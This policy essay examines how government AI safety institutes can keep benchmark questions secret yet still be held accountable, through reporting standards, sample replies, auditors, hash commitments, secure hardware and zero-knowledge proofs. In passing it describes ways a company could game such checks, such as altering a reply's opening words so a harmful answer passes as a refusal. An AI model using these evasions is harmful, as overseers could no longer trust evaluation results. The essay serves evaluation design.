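Due process roughly means that people can find out the rule before the government applies it to them, learn the reasons for a decision, reply to the evidence and have someone independent review the result. A government can provide all of this without publishing its test questions. For example, if it tells a company that its model found flaws in a certain kind of software, the company could dispute the finding without seeing the full benchmark.

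A chance to reply matters because even a good test can flag more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose the government tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches nine of the 10 but also flags 10% of the 190 safe models, or 19. About two thirds of the 28 flagged models are therefore safe. The developers of those safe models have good reason to ask for the evidence and the test's error rate, and without a hearing they may be unable to get the mistake corrected.

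The developer of the one dangerous model that passed has no reason to complain, and the hospital or bank that the model later helps someone attack has no part in the process. A right of appeal for developers would correct only the errors that hurt developers. Outside auditors or Congress would have to look for the others.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which an administration gives one political party early access to a powerful model and refuses the other, or delays a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Outsiders would look for such abuse in the 46 pages about trusted partners, but those pages also contain much of the information that companies could most justifiably keep secret for commercial reasons.

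The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. This seems better than requiring a full hearing before every restriction, because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm before the hearing ended. A short block followed by a prompt review would limit the harm from either restricting a safe model or leaving a dangerous one available.

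The Freedom of Information lawsuit could provide part of that review. A judge can read withheld records in private and order the government to release any parts it has no good reason to keep secret. But the judge would be deciding whether the secrecy was lawful, and would have no reason to check whether the benchmark measures hacking ability correctly.

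## What can be disclosed or audited without publishing the questions

Testing experts could check whether a secret benchmark works, though a judge won't, and an institute can help them without publishing the questions it still uses. It can describe the test in more detail, release some of the model's replies, publish part of the test or its old questions, or show everything to an auditor. These options expose different errors. For example, a fuller description would reveal that a sample is too small, but only someone who reads the questions can find errors in the answer key.

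### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, a baseline for comparison (usually human), and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

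Evaluators can meet most of the criteria without revealing any questions. They should state how many questions they used and, if they used only part of a longer test, how they chose that part. They should describe the grader and, if it is an AI, state whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other AI graders. They should also report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results.

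Evaluators should also explain which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score is only a reason to test further.

One criterion does call for a sample question and answer, but evaluators can black out the dangerous parts. The paper's example asks how to enhance a certain property of a pathogen, both blacked out. Four steps of the answer are also left out, with a note that they ran to about 600 words. Readers still learn that the test demands long written procedures and that this question is of average difficulty.

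If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator can show it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A company can use a state institute for this, but a state institute would need another outside body.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a report can meet the standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed.

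CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI invited comments but didn't plan to publish them, even though the guide is meant to promote transparency.

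The international network of government testers, which includes the United States, built on this draft in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). Its members recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, inspect the questions by hand where possible, and record each change to the prompts or rubrics and its effect on the results. They also recommend comparing automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample. The guide mentions keeping questions or answers private as a way to reduce contamination, but it doesn't cover refusal tests or the design of new tests, so it is least useful for the tests that institutes write themselves and hide.

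The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* applies to a wider range of tests. It favours maximum transparency by default, with different amounts of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the model's developer. The public might learn how the evaluator built and checked a dataset of dangerous questions, while another government's institute might also receive the jailbreaks that worked.

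The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which they can do without revealing anything about the questions. CAISI would then have to mention its duty to help ensure American dominance in standards, and CAICT would have to mention its work with Alibaba.

### How CAICT and CAISI measure up

McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. The table applies six of STREAM's criteria to CAICT's assessment of 15 coding models and to the refusal tests in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

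| Criterion | CAICT, coding models | CAISI, refusal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Misuse and faulty code, combined in one risk grade | Openly malicious hacking requests; "sensitive" biology queries |
| Sample question and answer | None | None |
| Number of questions | More than 15,000 in the set | 30 on hacking; no number for biology |
| Origin of the questions | Open-source code made risky, then combined with known attacks | Written by CAISI, which lists the hacking topics |
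| Models | 15 models from three families | Each model named, with most settings |
| Results | Averages and mostly anonymous grades | A rate for each named model |

CAISI does better overall, mainly because it names the models beside their results, but CAICT explains more about how it made its questions. Neither provides a sample question, although a redacted one would be fairly safe to publish. CAICT, for example, could print a coding request with the harmful instructions blacked out.

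CAISI also gives the uncertainty of its capability scores, such as 41.7 ± 4.5 for GLM-5.2 on PortBench. For the refusal tests, the most useful addition would be the AI graders' error rates, because readers could use them to correct the reported results. The number of biology queries would be the next most useful, and neither figure would help an attacker.

### Releasing some of the replies

Someone has to read the replies to find errors such as a grader mistaking an apology for a refusal, because even a very detailed description won't reveal them.

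NIST advises evaluators to share transcripts of their tests and gives the example of SWE-bench, whose maintainers had published logs of the models' attempts. When users discovered that models could find the correct fix in a project's version history, they could use the logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. Evaluators who want to keep a test set hidden can instead share data from a representative subset of the tasks.

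A modest sample of replies is enough to catch a common grading error. In the earlier example of 200 harmful requests, the grader wrongly counted 12 replies as refusals. If the institute released 50 replies chosen at random, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the 12. If the grader had made only two mistakes, the chance of including at least one would be 44%.

The choice has to be random, because an institute that picks its own examples can leave out the embarrassing ones. An outsider could draw the random numbers after the institute has fixed its list of replies. The institute would also have to replace the 50 requests, since a chatbot's reply often gives away the question. That would be a small loss for CAICT, but CAISI has only 30 hacking requests in total.

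### Practice and hidden halves

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes part of its AILuminate safety benchmark and keeps the rest hidden. It says that several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and that it then split them into a practice test and an official test. Each test has 12,000 prompts per language, covering 12 types of hazard. The benchmark is available in English, French and Chinese.

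MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists several versions of the test.

| Version | Prompts | Grader | Access to the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source | Anyone |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | On request |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | On request |
| Official | 12,000 | Private | Hidden |

Companies can use practice results internally, but only official results can appear under the MLCommons name.

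A developer can train a model on the practice half of the prompts but not on the official half. If the halves are equally difficult, a model that does clearly better on the practice half has probably been tuned to it. The large number of prompts makes this comparison precise. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts and the prompts are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.6 percentage points between the halves. With only 500 prompts in each half, chance could produce a gap of 2.5 points.

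The practice score has to come from the online version, because the offline version uses a different grader, and that difference alone could create a gap.

A model with no gap between its practice and official scores may still have been tuned to the test. The same suppliers wrote both sets of prompts, so training on the practice prompts may also help with similar official ones. Opoku and Banahene found that most of the gain from training on some wordings of a question carried over to wordings that the models hadn't trained on. A developer who runs the online practice test can also learn which answers the private grader scores highly, and using that knowledge would raise both scores. Detecting such tuning would take a third set of prompts by different writers, and preferably a different grader.

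Outsiders can also use the practice half to estimate how many prompts in the hidden half are faulty. If reviewers check 500 random practice prompts and find 25 faulty ones, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If MLCommons divided the prompts at random, the hidden half should have a similar rate, although outsiders wouldn't know which of its prompts were faulty.

Splitting a test makes it more expensive, because the evaluator needs roughly twice as many questions. It also gives developers thousands of examples to imitate. The Canadian institute warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so an evaluator has to withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. Splitting is also unsuitable for dangerous biology questions, because the published half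 would still be dangerous.

### Old questions and vetted readers

An institute can also publish a set of questions once it has finished using them. NIST has done something similar since 1992 with TREC, a regular exercise for developers of search systems. Participants receive a set of queries and a collection of documents. Their systems return the documents that seem most relevant, and human assessors judge their relevance. Participants need the queries to take part, so only the answers are secret during the exercise. NIST later publishes the queries and the judgements, so anyone can dispute an assessor's decision or test a new system on the same material.

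CAICT could easily publish its questions after using them. If it used 7,343 new questions every quarter, a bank of a million would last more than 30 years. CAISI would have to write new hacking requests each time, which is more work per question, but it would need only 30.

Replacing every question at once would make it hard to compare new models with old ones. An institute could avoid this by replacing a third of the questions in each round and using the rest to put the old and new tests on one scale. CAISI's item response model already puts whole benchmarks on one scale.

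Outsiders could find wrong answer keys, repeated questions and unfair rubrics in an old test, but by then officials might have acted on the result. The institute should therefore publish each model's old scores along with the questions, so that readers can work out which results were wrong.

Some questions will always be too dangerous to publish, but a few researchers could still read them. The Canadian institute would allow this for people with a legitimate need, after careful vetting. MLCommons already has a mild form of restricted access, since it publishes only a tenth of its practice set and provides the full set on request. People who request it can study the style of the prompts but can't check the official ones.

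Each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. If every reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the questions, the total risk is about 5% with five readers and 26% with 30. An institute can reduce the risk by having researchers work on its premises, on computers without an internet connection. Keeping the choice of readers fair is harder. An institute could favour researchers who are likely to be friendly, and those it approves may hesitate to criticise it if they want to be invited back.

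### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's tests of face recognition software show that people can trust results from data they will never see. Developers send NIST a compiled program that follows a published specification. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photographs it doesn't share with the developers, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. The program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and a score above a threshold counts as a match.

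NIST then calculates two error rates. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the program accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so a developer can't look good by reporting only one. CAICT's two scores serve a similar purpose, but NIST publishes its error rates beside each developer's name.

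Public rules and named results are an important reason people trust NIST's face recognition tests. NIST also sells no face recognition products, and it has published results that were awkward for the industry. In 2019, it tested 189 programs from 99 developers and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Asian or African American people as two white people.

AI safety tests lack several of these advantages. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, but experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's response is safe. NIST keeps its photographs on its own computers, and an institute can do the same with its safety questions only if it can run the model itself. A visa photograph in a test closely resembles one at a real border, while attackers keep inventing new ways to get harmful help from a chatbot. CAISI's political position is different too.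 It compares American models with those of an "adversary", and the Commerce Secretary has used its results to praise American AI.

In July 2026, NIST announced a programme called the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses hidden data to test more general models. It will start with large vision language models, which handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The approach should work best for tasks with a factual answer, such as reading a number from a chart, and would be much harder to apply to refusals.

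### Terms for outside auditors

An auditor can read the current questions, the rubrics and all the replies, and so can find errors that the other options miss or reveal too late. Most of the recent proposals are about auditing companies, but their terms would also suit a state institute.

Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, in January 2026. Its purpose is to end AI companies' practice of evaluating their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it wants to make outside audits of the leading companies "effective and universal". *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's proposed levels of assurance, which range from limited to very high. At each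 higher level, auditors get more access and check more thoroughly.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, is more cautious and supports outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm a company's findings, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. A company that decides for itself when an audit is appropriate can avoid one if it expects a bad result.

Access is of little use to an auditor if the evaluator hasn't kept good records. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle high-risk conversations about mental health, is a good example of record-keeping. It follows AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The researchers publish the model configurations and the results for each type of risk, but hold back some test material. They also keep the ratings, every version of the rubrics and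 the full history of how they reached a consensus. An auditor could use these records to trace a disputed score back to the people who set the standard for it.

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then stop paying an auditor who criticised its model. The companies could still stop paying into the fund altogether if they disliked audits in general, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

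Auditors also need the right to publish. If the client can block a report, readers can't tell whether an audit found nothing or found something embarrassing. A reasonable contract would let the client remove dangerous details by a fixed deadline, but not the auditor's conclusion, the number of errors or the note that something was removed.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a request from President Trump's AI task force to hire auditors by 31 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Each company must also set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, but there are no penalties for missing the deadline.

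The companies will choose their own auditors before they have agreed what the auditors should check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines for standards on internal controls and for reviews by company boards fall in January. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to start with the company's own idea of what is safe.

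### Who audits a state institute?

The December agreement covers companies but not the government's own tests. There appears to be no published outside audit of a hidden test at CAICT, CAISI or UK AISI.

The United States and the United Kingdom already have public auditors who could audit the undisclosed test sets. The Government Accountability Office reports to Congress and the National Audit Office to Parliament, so neither answers to the department that runs its country's institute. Both have experience with sensitive programmes, but they would need outside specialists to judge a rubric on growing viruses. China also has a national audit office, but it is part of the same central government as CAICT's ministry.

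Foreign institutes have specialists who could do an audit. The Canadian institute suggests sharing sensitive findings with members of the international network, and the same arrangement could cover audits. But China isn't a member, and an audit of CAISI by its close British partner might not persuade anyone in Beijing. Singapore is a member and has good relations with both China and the United States, so it might be a more acceptable auditor.

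A private auditor could work for any of the institutes, but probably not if it also had contracts with the companies the institutes test. A firm that OpenAI pays would be a poor judge of whether CAISI had compared OpenAI's models fairly with DeepSeek's.

Checking the grading could take little time. If CAISI sent its 30 hacking requests to eight models, with and without a jailbreak, it would have 480 replies. At three minutes each, an expert could read them all in three working days of eight hours. For a much larger test like CAICT's, an auditor could check 400 random replies. If the grader had marked 10% of those wrongly, the error rate for the whole test would probably be between 7% and 13%.

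Choosing a trustworthy auditor is harder than paying one for three days' work. The auditor also has to be sure that the institute has handed over the questions and replies it actually used. Cryptography can help with the technical part of this problem.

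## Cryptographic and hardware proofs that a hidden test was run as described

An institute could pass an audit by handing over a cleaned-up copy of its test, with questions no model ever answered. Hash commitments, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs make this substitution much harder. They can show that an institute followed a stated procedure, but not that its questions were fair, correct or relevant.

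| Technique | Inputs | Output | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Questions, grading rules and random salts | Published hashes, and later some of the questions | The hash function and a fair random draw |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted questions and model weights | A signed score, with hashes of the model, questions and test program | The maker of the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and questions, both known to whoever makes the proof | A result and a proof that anyone can check | The mathematics and the checking program |

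### Committing to the questions in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody has published a way to find two files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. So if an institute publishes the hash of its questions before a test, it can't swap the questions afterwards without being caught.

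The institute also has to add a salt, a long random string, to each question before hashing it. Otherwise a developer who guessed a question could hash the guess and look for a match. The salted hash is called a commitment. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a locked box, because nobody else can see inside and the owner can't change the contents before opening it.

A protocol for a test with 1,000 questions could work like this:

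1. The institute combines each question with its answer, its grading rule and its own random salt.
2. It publishes the 1,000 hashes, plus a hash of the grading program.
3. It tests the model and publishes the score, with salted hashes of the replies and marks.
4. A public lottery held after step 3 picks 50 numbers between 1 and 1,000.
5. The institute reveals those 50 questions with their salts, rules, replies and marks. Anyone can recalculate the hashes and read the material.

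Suppose 5% of the questions, or 50 of the 1,000, are faulty. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

C(950, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 0.07

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The sample therefore has a 93% chance of including at least one faulty question. It is much less sensitive to rare faults. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions were faulty, it would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

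The lottery matters because an institute that could secretly repeat the draw would need only about 14 attempts, on average, to get a sample without faults. Election officials deal with the same problem when they check a vote count by hand. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how they fix the list of ballots before drawing a sample with a public random seed.

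Each question needs its own salt. If all 1,000 questions shared one salt, revealing it with the first 50 would let developers test their guesses about the other 950.

The protocol uses up 50 of the institute's questions per round, which CAICT could easily spare. It would work poorly for CAISI's 30 hacking requests, because revealing 10 of them would use up a third of the test. If two of the 30 were faulty, there would still be a 44% chance that the sample included neither.

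Some test makers already publish commitments. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics, published a SHA-256 hash covering its 1,200 hidden items, and further hashes that fix the wording and the grader. A program generates the items from a secret key, so if they leak, a new key produces a new set. A program can generate calculation questions by changing the numbers, but people have to write questions about why a laboratory procedure failed.

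CAISI said it had chosen its tests before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, and it could have supported this by publishing a hash of its test plan beforehand. The hash would have revealed nothing about the plan, and once CAISI released the plan, critics could have checked it against the hash. An institute could still publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the most convenient one, so it should publish a single numbered hash for each round.

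Rajore and colleagues point out that an institute could also commit to good questions and then test the model on poor ones. The hashed replies in step 3 help if the model is open-weight, because outsiders can run the 50 revealed questions themselves. They can also compare the sample with the published score. If the institute reported 90%, about 45 of the 50 replies should have passed, and fewer than 41 would be suspicious. Outsiders can't rerun the questions on a closed model that its owner has since withdrawn.

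### Questions and weights inside a protected processor

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It can also sign a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer controls. Checking this signature from outside is called remote attestation.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a testing system on this basis. When the protected environment starts, it creates a new encryption key and signs a statement about the key and its own software. The company and the evaluator check the signature. The company then sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions and test program, all encrypted so that only the protected environment can read them. The environment runs the test and releases one overall score, signed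 together with hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The signed record goes into a public log. Customers can later get signed replies showing that they are using a model with the same hash.

This arrangement hides the questions from the company and the weights from the evaluator. But it releases only the overall score, so nobody can read the replies to check for grading errors, such as an apology counted as a refusal. To allow such checks, the parties would have to agree beforehand to release a random sample of replies.

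The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use graphics chips (GPUs), the usual hardware for language models. Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
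| Ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The protected test cost 2.2 times as much as the same test on an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The 21.7-fold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues report compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. A signed score for a compressed copy may therefore be a poor guide to the model that customers use.

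Protected GPUs slow a test down much less. Rajore and colleagues had already tried the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, took 0.0535 seconds per sample in that mode and 0.0530 without it, about 1% longer. Schnabl and colleagues, however, expected a complete system on such chips to have an overhead of around five times. They also noted that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together, which ruled out models too large for one chip.

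Rajore and colleagues also tested secure multi-party computation, an alternative that needs no special hardware. The company's and the evaluator's computers exchange scrambled messages to calculate the result together, and neither side learns the other's secrets. For Llama 2 this took 12.3 seconds per sample, more than 200 times as long as an ordinary test. The 5,153 samples would have required about 199 terabytes of traffic.

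Secure hardware has proved vulnerable to attack, and Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes. In an active attack, the host computer interferes with the protected program as it runs. Memory aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which can let an attacker bypass the protection. Once researchers discover a weakness, users can stop accepting signatures from the affected software, but that doesn't help if the questions or weights have already leaked.

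Running the test on several makers' hardware makes the score harder to forge but makes a leak of the questions or model weights more likely. Suppose each of three systems independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. There is about a 0.01% chance that all three are compromised, which would let an attacker forge every signature. There is a 14% chance that at least one is compromised, which could leak the questions or weights.

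The hardware makers Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so Chinese officials may not accept their signatures as proof that CAISI ran a test properly. Still, CAISI could use this hardware to show DeepSeek, without revealing PortBench, that it had tested the correct weights with the recommended settings. At present DeepSeek has to take CAISI's word for both.

### The pilot with Singapore

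Google DeepMind has tried a test of this kind with a government institute. It announced the project in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). According to a machine-written DoNews item, *谷歌推出全球首个AI模型双盲评估机制* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute was a partner and the test ran in Confidential Space, a protected environment. The test hid the weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google.

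The pilot is good evidence that a company and an outside evaluator can keep their secrets from each other while testing a commercial model. This could let an institute test a closed model without its hidden test becoming semi-private. But Flash Lite is a small, inexpensive model from 2025, and governments worry most about much larger ones. Confidential Space is also a Google product, so the evaluators had to rely partly on technology from the company they were testing.

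There appears to have been no similar pilot of zero-knowledge proofs with a government institute.

### Proving a result without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer. To prove it, the model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model and records the intermediate results. A program turns this record into polynomials that satisfy a set of equations only if every step of the calculation was correct.

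The verifier checks the equations at random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the random point is one of 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false record has roughly a 1 in 2¹⁰⁴ chance of passing. In practice, the program gets its random points by hashing the record, so the owner can publish one proof for everyone to check.

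South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs to show that models with private weights had reached stated scores on public questions. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes how to hide the questions too, by calculating their hash inside the proof and publishing only the hash.

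A zero-knowledge proof hides the test questions only from the people who check it. Whoever makes the proof needs both the questions and the model's weights, so a company that proves its own score has to see the hidden test. An institute can avoid this by making the proof itself, but only if it has the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore protect hidden questions best when the model is open-weight, and secure hardware is the better choice for closed models.

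### Larger models and lower costs

Proofs now require much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

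FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. It uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The only earlier system to prove Llama 4 Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

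At this speed, one H100 would take about 19 hours to prove a test the size of CAICT's first round, with 7,343 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would fill 138 gigabytes, and checking them at 17 seconds each would take one computer about 35 hours. An institute could manage this, but few members of the public would bother to check every proof.

The proofs don't yet cover everything such a test would need. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, explains that by default a FlashProve proof checks only the single most likely next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, but FlashProve has to use a looser rule to check a long reply. Its limit of 1,024 tokens also excludes most agent tasks, including those in PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which produced much of the disputed gap between American and Chinese models.

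Sable can prove entire replies and handles sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends the system for open-weight models. Sable could suit the 50 revealed questions in the commitment protocol, which no longer need to be secret. Proving all 50 replies would cost about $3.

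FlashProve and Sable both prove the behaviour of an altered copy of the model. AI companies run their models with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly between machines. A proof needs exact results, so both systems replace the calculations with whole-number versions. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores change less, and the copies of two Qwen3 models stay within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. Safety test results could change more, because one different word near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into compliance.

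Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *FlashProve-Next* by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding errors. But under the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, which is Song's main concern. It is far too lenient for a refusal test, because a company could make a harmful reply look like a refusal by changing its first few words. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs take 6.6 times as much work and would still allow this.

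For state institutes, the most practical use of these proofs may be to show that the public is getting the model the institute tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants in a workshop run by the research organisation FAR.AI considered this feasible and commercially useful. Such a proof would expose a company that gave the institute a safer version than its customers get. But a proof about the weights doesn't cover the separate filters and classifiers around a closed model, and Song's system also leaves out external classifiers. A company could weaken these safeguards after the test without changing the model's hash.

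The software that makes and checks the proofs can also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify its main security properties. But Pogorelec reports that they don't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

### Valid proofs of wrong scores

Secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof can confirm that an institute ran the test it committed to, even if the test itself is flawed. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on Humanity's Last Exam and 43% on the version repaired by Alibaba's team. If an institute had used the original version as a hidden test, a valid proof could have confirmed the 33% score.

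Proof that a test was run as described doesn't show that it measures the right thing. A signed record could confirm that a model refused all 30 of CAISI's hacking requests, but not that those requests resemble what attackers ask. It could also confirm that CAICT's grader followed its rules when it marked an answer as politically unacceptable, but critics abroad would still object to the rules.

Of the methods described here, only the random sample of revealed questions gives outsiders something to judge for themselves. An institute could combine it with secure hardware, which would run the test and release the model's replies to the 50 sampled questions along with the score. Specialists would still have to read the replies. If the questions were about growing pathogens, the institute would have to show the sample to vetted readers instead of publishing it.
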